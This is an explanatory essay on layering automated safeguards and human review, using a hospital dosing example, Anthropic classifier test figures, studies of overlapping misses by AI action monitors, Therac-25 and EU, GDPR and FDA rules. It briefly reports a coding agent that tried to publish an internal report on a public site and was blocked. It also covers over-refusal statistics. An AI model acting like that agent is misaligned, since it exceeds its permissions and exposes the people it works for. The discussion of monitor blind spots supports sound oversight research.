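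In August 2026, two months after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reduced the model's biology blocks by about 85%, but it kept blocking work such as virology and toxicology that could also help someone do harm. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the aim was to reduce false positives. Anthropic was worried about biological weapons, so it is unlikely to have removed so many blocks if it thought most of them were stopping dangerous requests. The original rule was presumably much too broad, and the classifier could not have detected this on its own because it was trained to apply that rule.

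Developers may find it hard to reduce refusals of harmless requests without weakening protection. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a comparison of 32 leading models in which those with higher safety scores also tended to refuse more harmless requests, with a rank correlation of 0.89. However, Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5 suggest that a developer can do well on both safety and avoiding unnecessary refusals.

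*Blind Refusal* is mainly about a different mistake. Models often refuse to help people get round a rule without considering whether the rule is just, whether its maker had the authority to impose it, or whether it applies fairly to the case. A tenant might want help getting round a ban that the landlord had no right to impose, and a thoughtful person would ask about the ban before refusing. But if a model decided for itself which rules deserve obedience, dishonest users would have an easy argument for getting its help. An organisation may therefore reasonably prefer a model that refuses too often, as long as someone can grant exceptions.

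The people affected can't always ask for a human review, because they may not know what they have lost. Patro saw that a classifier had rejected his request, but a doctor whose AI omits a useful treatment from its list may see nothing wrong. Amer and colleagues point out that users who are told about a filter still don't know what it removed, which could include a warning or a remedy that somebody needs. They don't claim to have found a case, but such omissions would be hard to find even if they were common.

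### What people are for, besides catching errors

Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers often require a person in an automated process without deciding what that person should do. They identify nine possible roles, and only some involve making the output more accurate:

| Role | At the hospital |
|---|---|
| Corrective | The pharmacist fixes a wrong dose, adapts it to an unusual patient, or notices that the system undertreats women's pain |
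| Resilience | Staff take over when the system breaks down |
| Justificatory | Someone explains to a patient why the hospital refused a drug |
| Dignitary | A patient deals with a person about a decision that matters to them |
| Accountability | Someone answers for a harmful dose |
| Stand-in | The pharmacist's signature shows that the hospital has done something about the risk |
| Friction | Waiting for approval slows the system down |
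| Warm body | The pharmacist keeps a job |
| Interface | Someone helps patients use the system |

Software can do some of a reviewer's work. A timer can slow a system down, and a dose table may catch simple arithmetic errors more reliably than a tired pharmacist. A stand-in may contribute nothing to safety. The case for a human reviewer is stronger where the job is to judge context, give reasons and answer for the result.

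An assumption built into a system can be right for most patients but wrong for one. In an example from Crootof and colleagues, a system that estimates the risk of a treatment assumes that doctors can give a blood transfusion if something goes wrong. For a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, the estimate is much too low. The hospital could add a rule for such patients, but it would also need one for a clinic that has run out of blood, and for situations nobody has imagined yet. A doctor who knows the patient can adjust without a new rule.

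If people adjust every case, the organisation loses the consistency that made fixed rules attractive, and similar patients may get different treatment depending on who is on duty. People who make exceptions can also introduce their own errors and biases. Crootof and colleagues compare the problem to criminal sentencing, where guidelines treat similar offenders alike but leave out some facts that a fair judge would consider.

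The argument about giving reasons works better against learned constraints than against hard ones. A classifier may give no usable reason for a block, but a dose table can give an exact one, such as "more than 20 mg a week". That reason may also be more honest than a person's. Crootof and colleagues warn that someone who signs off a system's decision without understanding it may invent a justification afterwards. However, a dose table can't consider a reply, whereas a pharmacist can change the decision if the doctor answers that the patient has cancer. This ability to reconsider is much of the reason some laws let people demand human intervention.

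Some people want humans to make decisions even when they are no more accurate. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. Those opinions might change as people get used to AI, and an institution could exploit them by adding a human who has no real influence on the decision. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives a reason that doesn't depend on public opinion: whoever judges others should be subject to the same laws, and a computer program, unlike a judge, could never be a defendant. This is a serious argument about courts, but it is much weaker for a weekly dose of methotrexate, where most patients would presumably choose whichever arrangement was least likely to give them a harmful dose.

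### Answering for a decision, or only taking the blame

A named reviewer gives an injured patient someone to hold responsible. Crootof and colleagues accept that this can be fair if the person has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Without those, the person may be only a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for everyone else.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest operator can absorb the blame, protecting the technology's reputation and the people who designed and bought it.

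One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One of them raised the nose, which made the plane stall, or lose lift. When the nose was extremely high, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the sensors froze.

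American headlines concentrated on the pilots' mistakes. The pilots did make mistakes, but Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on that plane. The two junior pilots also had little practice flying by hand because they had long relied on the autopilot. Under the certification rules Elish describes, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over, and whatever goes wrong after that counts as the pilot's failure.

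Elish doesn't claim this always happens. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The technicians couldn't see that it had malfunctioned, and investigators had spent months on the accidents and blamed the manufacturer before the press reported them. Regulators likewise fined Citigroup for the trader's mistaken basket of shares because the bank's controls had been too weak. Elish also writes mainly about public blame rather than legal liability, and she acknowledges that automation has made flying much safer overall.

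Her argument nevertheless implies that the hospital's pharmacist is in a bad position. Unlike the Therac-25 technicians, the pharmacist can see every draft, and the signature on the fatal one will be easier to find than the person who decided that one pharmacist could check them all. If the hospital disciplines the pharmacist but doesn't change the workload, it will have held someone responsible without making the next patient any safer.

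*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* calls such an arrangement "fictional human oversight", meaning that someone appears to supervise the system but cannot in practice exercise independent judgement. To test for it, the paper recommends planting errors and counting how many the reviewers find. It also recommends setting a minimum review time for important decisions, giving reviewers the original evidence, protecting them when they object, and deciding in advance which failures will stop the system.

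The paper is a perspective piece with no new data, and its definition leaves out reviewers who are able to judge but don't. The testers in Anthropic's experiment could read and refuse each command, yet they approved most of the dangerous ones. They seem to have been able to judge the commands but not to have done so. Planting errors would expose this problem as well as an inability to judge, whereas checking reviewers' time and authority would find only the inability.

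There is still a case for having someone answer for a decision, but these criticisms weaken the case for making that person review every output. The committee that wrote the hospital's dose table chose the limits and can explain and change them, so it is much better placed than a reviewer to answer for a patient whom the table harms. The patient also needs someone on duty who can lift the block that day. In Philadelphia, the researchers looked every month for patients whose treatment the block had delayed, and they reported to a board that could end the trial but didn't have to approve any prescriptions.

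## How much safety does using both add?

Fatigue doesn't affect the hospital's dose table, and the pharmacist can recognise a patient whom the table's writers didn't consider. A hospital that uses both relies on each to stop errors the other misses. The gain depends on how good each one is and on how often both miss errors in the same drafts.

### When miss rates multiply

If two checks fail independently, the share of bad outputs that gets past both is the product of their miss rates:

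m = m₁ × m₂.

Suppose the hospital's filter misses 10% of dangerous drafts and the pharmacist misses 20%. Together they miss 2%. The AI produces 3,650 dangerous drafts a year, so 365 would get through with only the filter, 730 with only the pharmacist, and 73 with both.

The rates of false blocks roughly add together, because either check can stop a good draft. If each wrongly stops 2% of good drafts, together they stop almost 4%, or about 40 a day.

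The multiplication is valid only if a miss by one check makes a miss by the other no more likely. A common-cause failure breaks that condition. Suppose an arthritis patient's record wrongly lists cancer. The filter applies the limit for cancer and passes a daily dose of methotrexate. The pharmacist reads the same record and approves it. If a share c of dangerous drafts gets past both checks for reasons like this, and the checks otherwise fail independently, the total is

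m = c + (m₁ − c)(m₂ − c)/(1 − c).

If 5% of dangerous drafts get past both checks for a shared reason (c = 5%), the two checks together miss 5.8%, or 211 a year instead of the 73 expected if their misses were independent. The filter alone still misses 10% and the pharmacist alone 20%, so testing each one separately would not reveal the overlap.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the two extremes for ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. The chance that all ten fail at once is one in ten billion if they fail independently, and one in ten if they always fail together.

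### What people added to Anthropic's classifier

Anthropic's planted-command test is a rare case in which people and software judged the same dangerous items. Anthropic published the totals and the number of commands that only one of them stopped, and the rest follows by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
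| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone let through 11.0% of the commands. Requiring approval from both the classifier and the testers would have let through 110, or 10.4%. If their failures had been independent, as the multiplication rule assumes, the figure would have been 9.5%. Adding the testers would therefore have cut the rate by about 0.6 percentage points, less than half of the predicted 1.5.

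Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). If the testers and the classifier had failed independently, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116, and a shortfall that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The commands that the classifier missed were probably harder for people to recognise too. A few hard commands that many testers saw could also account for much of the overlap in failures.

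The overlap matters less here than the testers' low catch rate. People who miss 86% of dangerous commands can't add much safety, even if the overlap is no greater than chance. At the 17% refusal rate from early in the sessions, about 9.1% of dangerous commands would still have got through if the failures were independent.

These figures may not predict what happens in a workplace where people review fewer, better-chosen cases. The testers met one dangerous command in a stream of routine requests, on projects that weren't theirs. Claude Code's users push back far more often on plans than on single commands, which suggests that they give some questions more thought. If people had caught half of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, 5.5% of the total would have got through. But the classifier had classified those commands as safe, so something else would have to select them for review,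 such as a fixed rule that a person must check every change to a live database.

### Pairs that miss different things

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different action monitors miss the same dangerous actions. One monitor consisted of 174 fixed rules that search the text of an action for known patterns. The others were language models that read the action and gave a verdict. On 560 actions that a monitor should have blocked, two of the pairs did as follows:

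| Pair | Missed by each alone | Predicted if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The number of actions that both language models missed was almost five times what the multiplication rule predicts. By the formula above, a shared cause would have to account for nearly half of each model's misses. The two models came from the same company, but pairing models from different companies brought no clear advantage in the cases where Yang had reliable records of which model had answered.

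One explanation is that some actions are hard for any language model to judge. Yang estimates that this difficulty accounts for between 32% and 62% of the excess, depending on how one measures it, and concludes that the data can't determine the share. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a related danger when AI models write, defend and test software. If similar models do all three jobs, the ones defending and testing the software tend to overlook the flaws that the one writing it tends to introduce. The paper cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

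A check's accuracy when used alone is a poor guide to what it adds to other checks. Yang gave the rule-based monitor extra rules for cloud services, which cut its misses by 20%. But adding the improved monitor to a set of three language models caught nothing that adding the original did not. Some sets of three models missed 19 to 25 of the 560 actions. The original rules caught 17 to 22 of those, while a fourth language model caught at most six.

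The fixed rules did well in a test where developers had tuned them on some of the actions and patched them after seeing others. They missed 53% of a separate set that they weren't written for. Only seven actions in the table got past both the rules and the model, and no attacker was trying to evade both, so Yang doesn't claim to have established that the two monitors are independent. The test also had no human reviewer. A pharmacist who phones the doctor has evidence that no filter has, which is a reason to expect the pharmacist to miss different errors, but one who quickly reads the same record as the filter may have no extra evidence.

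### Which drafts should the pharmacist read?

Suppose the hospital's filter stops 9 of the day's 10 dangerous drafts and 20 of the 990 good ones. It has then blocked 29 drafts and passed 971. The pharmacist's time can go to either pile, or to a random sample of the drafts that passed:

| What the pharmacist reads | Drafts a day | Dangerous drafts among them | Time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
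| Everything the filter passed | 971 | 1 | 49 hours |
| Everything the filter blocked | 29 | 9 | 1.5 hours |
| A random sample of what it passed | 50 | One every 19 days, on average | 2.5 hours |

Reading all 971 drafts that the filter passed is the only arrangement that could catch most of the dangerous ones it missed. This would take six full-time pharmacists to look for one dangerous draft a day, when the prevalence effect is at its worst. It also wouldn't help the patients whose 20 good drafts the filter blocked.

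Reviewing the 29 blocked drafts is a much better use of an hour and a half. Nearly a third of them are dangerous, so the pharmacist has a reason to look closely, and the filter can show which rule each draft broke. But this review can't find the dangerous draft that passed the filter. Its main benefit is getting medicine to the 20 patients whose safe drafts were blocked.

Letting the pharmacist release blocked drafts can also make the hospital less safe than the filter alone. If the pharmacist mistakenly releases 20% of the nine dangerous drafts blocked each day, almost two reach the ward, in addition to the one that the filter missed. A more cautious pharmacist, with the same sensitivity as in the earlier illustration, could release 18 of the 20 good drafts and only one dangerous draft every two days. That may be optimistic, because a good draft that the filter blocked probably resembles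 a dangerous one. Having the doctor write a new order, which then goes through the filter again, would be safer than letting the pharmacist override the block.

Claude Code already involves people when its classifier blocks an action. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions include a block, so users make far fewer decisions than if they approved every command.

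Sending doubtful cases to a person helps only if a person decides them. One of Yang's language models flagged 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for human review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those flags count as catches, but 9.8% if nobody reviews the flagged actions and they go ahead.

Random sampling prevents little harm directly. Reading 50 of the 971 passed drafts gives the pharmacist about a 5% chance of seeing that day's dangerous one. But sampling helps estimate how many dangerous drafts the filter misses, which reviewing the blocked drafts cannot do. Over a year, a pharmacist who recognised every dangerous draft in the sample would find about 19. If a software update made the filter miss five dangerous drafts a day, the pharmacist would find one about every four days instead of every 19.

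American food assistance has a version of this arrangement. Each month, states draw a random sample of households, and auditors interview them again and look for new information. This takes far longer than an ordinary check, but it can reveal unreported income. The results determine each state's official error rate, and from October 2027 states with a rate of 6% or more must pay part of the cost of benefits.

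*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated ways to choose cases for a quicker check before payment. One used a statistical model to rank cases by risk. Another used a language model to flag specific discrepancies, such as a wage that didn't match the payslip. Using risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as combining them with the flags.

Much of that advantage comes from the simulation's assumptions. A flag takes five minutes to check, 80% of flags are real, and reviewers correct 80% of the real ones, so an hour's work fixes almost eight errors. Without a flag, checking one part of a case takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time, so an hour's work would fix only three errors even if every part had one. Chohlas-Wood found that the advantage remained under many changes to these numbers, but AI's ability to flag such errors well is still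 largely unproven. The simulated flags also never find undisclosed income, which leaves no trace in the file, so the random audits would still be needed to show how much of it the flags miss.

### How chemical plants count a person

Engineers who design chemical plants and fuel depots use layer of protection analysis to decide how much protection each safeguard adds. They estimate how often something will go wrong and multiply that by the chance that each safeguard fails, which gives an estimate of how often an accident will happen.

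*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance issued after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, gives the example of a weekly task that someone gets wrong 1 time in 100, or 0.52 times a year. If each mistake would overfill a petrol tank unless a safeguard stopped it, an operator who responds to an alarm but fails 1 time in 10 would reduce overflows to an estimated one in 19 years. Adding an automatic shut-off that fails 1 time in 100 would reduce them to one in about 1,900 years.

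A safeguard counts as a layer only if it can prevent the accident on its own, it is independent of the other layers and of whatever started the problem, and the site can check that it still works. An alarm alone fails the first condition because somebody has to hear it, work out what to do and be able to do it in time.

The guidance lets a site credit an ordinary alarm and its operator with at most a tenfold reduction in risk. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) uses the same limit and explains what a site must do to claim this credit. The operator needs enough time, written instructions and regular practice, and the site needs evidence that operators succeed. The site can claim no credit for the operator if the estimated failure rate is above one in ten, or if the job requires diagnosing a fault that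 nobody has seen before.

Operators at three companies passed all 98 of the drills that Bridges and colleagues report, but that doesn't show the limit is too harsh. The person running each drill handed the operator a card describing the alarm, so the drills didn't test whether operators would notice it. Anthropic's testers had to notice the danger themselves, and they failed 86% of the time. Their approval would earn no credit under these rules.

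Nobody has shown that a factor of ten is right for pharmacists or programmers, though the conditions behind that number apply to them better than the number itself. A pharmacist who decides on a blocked draft is in much the same position as an operator, with a clear signal and few cases. But the filter and that pharmacist can't count as two layers, because the pharmacist acts only when the filter blocks a draft.

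Reading the drafts that passed is closer to what the British guidance calls cross-checking. The guidance warns that checks often reduce risk less than people expect, for instance because the checker assumes that an experienced colleague got it right. It tells analysts to ask why the checker would notice an error that the first person missed. A check doesn't help if the checker relies on the same wrong source, or if finishing the task triggers the check and somebody forgets the task. Likewise, reviewing drafts doesn't alert a pharmacist to a medicine that the AI never suggested.

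The strictest rule, in the simplest form of the method, gives people no credit for correcting their own mistakes, because the tiredness or confusion that caused a mistake may still be there. By that standard, the warnings that Citigroup's trader dismissed offered no protection.

Chambers (2016), in slides for Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory, warns that the method suits complex systems poorly and that it is hard to show that an operator's various tasks are independent. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied a hypothetical AI company that uses coding agents internally. They argue that routine changes in how people work can weaken safeguards and make them depend on one another, even if no single safeguard breaks down. For example, a monitor that takes 30 minutes to raise an alert may no longer be fast enough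 for this year's agents.

### What happened when a machine lost its interlocks

The Therac-25, the radiation machine that overdosed six people between 1985 and 1987, shows how much safety an independent layer can add. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that stopped the beam if the machine wasn't set up correctly. The manufacturer replaced many of these with software checks in the Therac-25, as Leveson explains in *Medical Devices*.

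The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam about 100 times stronger, and a rotating turntable made it safe by moving a metal target and a filter into the beam's path. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the beam could hit the patient at close to full strength.

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electrons and quickly corrected it, which set off a software error. The screen showed that the settings were verified, but when she started the beam, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the one prescribed. She pressed the key to continue, as she usually did after such messages, and the machine fired again. The patient had received roughly 90 to 140 times the prescribed dose, and he died five months later.

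Several safeguards were supposed to protect the patient from the overdose, but the same software controlled the beam and checked the settings. The radiation sensors couldn't handle so strong a beam and gave a low reading, so the operator's screen was also wrong. Her video display of the treatment room was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken, so she had no independent evidence that anything was wrong until the patient pounded on the door.

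The Therac-20 contained the same software error, but its interlocks prevented any injuries. This comparison is unusually close to a controlled experiment, although the two machines differed in other ways. The interlocks also hid the error, which nobody recognised in the Therac-20 until after the Therac-25 accidents. An organisation should therefore record every time a safeguard is triggered and find out why, or it may later remove that safeguard as unnecessary.

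The manufacturer's safety analysis had put the chance that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion. It did not justify this figure and left out software errors. After an earlier accident, the company changed a switch and calculated that the machine was 100,000 times safer. Leveson points out that such calculations usually assume that failures are independent and leave out whatever is hard to quantify.

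The eventual repairs to the Therac-25 included a circuit that measures the radiation itself and shuts off the beam after a single unsafe pulse. Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) describes it as an independent mechanism that protects against many kinds of hardware and software fault, including undiscovered ones. Leveson's 30-year retrospective, *The Therac-25*, reports that software still often replaces hardware backups or controls the ones that remain. The hospital would make a similar mistake if it dropped its dose table because a new AI model could check its own doses.

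### Does each layer make the others careless?

A common objection to using both controls is that people relax when they know something else will catch their mistakes. The Therac-25 operator testified that her instructors had told her about "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. The British guidance warns that people can relax in the same way when somebody else will check their work.

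Carelessness can cancel the benefit of a second check, but only if the second check is weak. If the checks otherwise fail independently, adding one with miss rate m₂ lets more errors through only when it raises the first check's miss rate by a factor of more than 1/m₂. A pharmacist who misses 20% of dangerous drafts would have to miss more than ten times as many to outweigh the benefit of a filter that misses 10%, which is impossible. With a filter that misses 60%, the pharmacist's miss rate would only have to rise to just over 33%.

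A good filter can still do harm if people relying on it pay less attention, because more of the errors it doesn't check, for which m₂ is 1, then get through. Suppose eight of the ten dangerous drafts have wrong doses and two ignore an allergy, and the filter checks only doses. If relying on it raises the pharmacist's miss rate from 20% to 30% for both kinds of error, the number of dangerous drafts that reach the ward falls from 2.0 a day to 0.84, but allergy errors rise from 0.4 to 0.6. A hospital that counted only the total would miss that rise, so hospitals should plant both kinds of error when they test their pharmacists.

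A longer-term version of the objection concerns skill. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation that decides how much to spend on keeping its people able to find errors without an automatic checker. Skill is worth less while a good checker is working, so the organisation lets more of it go:

| | Errors caught while the checker works | Errors caught when it first fails |
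|---|---|---|
| Least informative checker | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| Most informative checker | 99.3% | 21.5% |

In this model, the organisation foresees the loss of skill and accepts it because practice costs money, so the loss happens even though nobody is lazy or overconfident. The figures are illustrative and don't describe any real workplace, although the Polish colonoscopy clinics suggest that the effect is possible.

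Even if people never recover their skill during an outage, the better checker still catches more errors on average unless it is out of action more than about 19% of the time. But that average matters less if errors cluster in outages, as they might if an attacker waited for one. During an outage, the organisation can catch more errors by accepting more false alarms. In the model, letting false alarms rise from 5% to 20% raises detection from 21.5% to 50.6% with no extra training.

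Relying on people during an outage can also require practice in advance. To keep an active licence, American reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, and those who fall short must complete 40 supervised hours before they return. In Gan and Gan's illustration, keeping enough skill to catch half of all errors during any outage adds about 15% to the costs of the organisation with the best checker. The hospital might prefer to stop releasing AI drafts whenever its filter is down, to avoid relying on the pharmacist alone. But doctors would then have to write the prescriptions themselves, so they would need practice too.

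## What do laws require of each kind of control?

Some laws that cover AI require limits inside the system, some require a person to check its outputs, and one gives people affected by a decision the right to have somebody review it. These laws rarely go into as much detail about the people they rely on as American law does for reactor operators, who must work a set number of shifts to stay in practice.

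### The order of measures in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, including many used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. A provider must identify the foreseeable risks of such a system and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. The European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the current wording of the rule, which lists three measures in its fifth paragraph:

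1. Eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible.
2. Where appropriate, add mitigation and control measures for risks that design can't eliminate.
3. Give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

For the methotrexate error, the form that offers only "weekly" for arthritis patients belongs to the first step. The dose table belongs to the second because it catches wrong doses that the form still allows, and a manual that warns pharmacists about daily methotrexate belongs to the third. A supplier that could easily have built the form but only printed the warning would struggle to show that it had followed the article.

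VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, by contrast sees no ranking of measures in the article and attributes the three-stage order to a technical standard, EN 18228. The wording partly supports VDE, because the provider must ensure all three measures and the article doesn't place training last. But the second measure covers only risks that the provider cannot eliminate, so a provider can't choose a filter for a risk that it could feasibly have designed out.

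A finished standard would help settle the question, because the Act presumes that a company complies if it follows a standard the EU has officially recognised. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. The rest were still under development, so for now providers must work from the article itself.

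### What Article 14 requires of people

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks, particularly those that persist despite the EU AI Act's other requirements. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

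Some "built-in" oversight measures work only if a person acts, so they are not built-in constraints. A stop button does nothing until somebody presses it, and a screen that puts the diagnosis next to the dose helps only if the pharmacist reads it.

The system must enable its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its limits, interpret its outputs, override them and stop it safely. It must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the only cognitive bias the Act names. The provider therefore has to support awareness of the bias, which is a much weaker duty than preventing it.

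*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. At the hospital, the supplier can display a warning on every draft, but the hospital decides whether a pharmacist has three minutes or 29 seconds to read each one. Awareness may not be enough. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had taken a 20-hour course on AI, and wrong advice still misled some of them.

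The duty is also hard to enforce. To prove that automation bias caused a pharmacist to approve a bad dose, a regulator would have to show that the pharmacist wouldn't have made the same mistake without seeing the draft. A single approved error isn't enough evidence of that.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists deployers' own duties, including a duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements match two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer: the power to intervene and enough knowledge to recognise a risk. The article doesn't mention the other two, self-control and the motivation to do the job properly. It doesn't mention time either. A court might decide that "support" includes enough colleagues to share the work, but the article sets no maximum workload and leaves deployers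 free to organise their own resources.

Some of the other duties could help reveal that a reviewer is failing. Deployers must monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and suspend the system's use if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. If the logs include the pharmacist's decisions, the hospital could compare approvals at the start and end of a shift.

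The EU's AI Act originally required companies to ensure that employees who work with AI understood it well enough. Under a 2026 amendment, companies need only take measures to support that understanding, partly because the stricter duty burdened small firms. The change concerns staff in general, whereas Article 26 covers the people who oversee high-risk systems.

### Two people for a biometric match

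The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which includes software that compares faces on camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it, which makes each of them a gate in Baum and Laux's terms.

The second checker adds little if both checkers make the same mistakes. They may do so, because the software selects people who look alike and some false matches could fool almost anyone. The Act requires the two to check separately but lets them use the same evidence. A second checker who found out where the matched person was that day would probably add more than one who looked at the same two photographs.

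The two-person rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A border post may not have a second trained officer on every shift, but a false match there can lead to a person's detention.

Police still face other limits when they search recordings for a suspect. They generally need authorisation, either beforehand or within 48 hours, from a court or from another authority whose decisions a court can review. They don't need it to first identify a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. Police also can't rely solely on the software's output to make a decision that harms someone's legal position. One officer's check might satisfy this last rule, which makes it a weaker safeguard than requiring checks by two people.

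### Does a human decision-maker take a system out of the high-risk class?

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), having a caseworker make every decision doesn't stop software for assessing benefit claims from being high-risk. A system's class depends on its intended purpose, and adding a person doesn't change that purpose. The EU AI Act also requires human oversight of every high-risk system, so it would be strange if complying with that requirement removed a system from the class.

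Human involvement can still help a provider show that the system does only a minor task. The Act exempts systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already completed, detect departures from past patterns of decisions, or prepare for an assessment. If the benefits software finds the relevant legal provisions and leaves the caseworker to apply them, the European Commission would probably treat that as preparation. But if it recommends refusing a particular claim, the draft treats its role as decisive, even though the caseworker can disagree.

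A system cannot be exempt if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their finances, health or behaviour. A provider also cannot avoid the rules by dividing one system into several harmless-looking parts, because the draft requires the combined system to be assessed.

The exemption for detecting patterns comes closest to defining adequate review. For example, a tool may flag that a teacher has graded one student unusually harshly, but this must not lead to a change in the grade without "proper" human review, which the draft describes as meaningful and comprehensive. Clicking "agree" would not be enough; the reviewer has to consider the tool's result together with what the teacher took into account. The tool has to give information about the discrepancy as well as flag it.

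The European Commission published the non-binding draft on 19 May 2026. Its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page gave 23 July as the end of the consultation. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have done so by early December.

The high-risk rules don't apply yet either. The EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It attributed the postponement to late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The hospital's system would probably fall under the later date, as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. The ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent already applies, and it relies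 mainly on built-in safeguards.

### When a score counts as the decision

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

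This human safeguard comes later than a pharmacist's approval. A person steps in only if somebody asks, and the decision may already have taken effect by then. That suits errors that the affected person can see and the reviewer can't, such as the letters that never reached Michigan's benefit claimants. It does little for someone who doesn't know that a system made a mistake.

The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee approve every result. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions. They said that human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

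The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a harder version of the problem in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained the general method but kept the details secret. It also argued that it only supplied information, while its customers made the decisions.

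The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal. The lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the agency that could explain the score would have no duty to do so under the rules on automated decisions.

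Under the ruling, an automated step can still be unlawful even if a person makes the final decision. But the court didn't say how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply, and how often the lender's decisions match the scores is an imperfect measure of reliance. Suppose a loan officer refuses 95 of 100 applicants with low scores. The officer may have copied the scores without thinking, or may have read all 100 files carefully and found the five people whose scores were wrong. Asking the officer to assess applications with planted errors would help tell the two apart.

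### A doctor who can check, and an order nobody has time to check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. Congress exempted certain software for health professionals in 2016, and the FDA explains the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance that it revised in January 2026. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
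- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports a professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on them.

The fourth condition makes the possibility of human review a reason to regulate the software less. The FDA recommends that developers describe the intended patients, the data the software uses, how its logic works and how well it performed in tests. Urgency counts against an exemption, because a doctor who must act within minutes may not have time to examine the basis for the software's output.

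The 2026 revision made the policy more permissive. Under the 2022 version, software generally had to offer a list of options, and a single recommendation could make it a device. The FDA now says that it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The hospital's system might benefit from this when it drafts one dose with the diagnosis and a prescribing reference beside it. In the European draft guidelines, by contrast, a specific recommendation is a reason not to exempt a system. (The comparison is loose, because that exemption doesn't cover AI in medical devices.)

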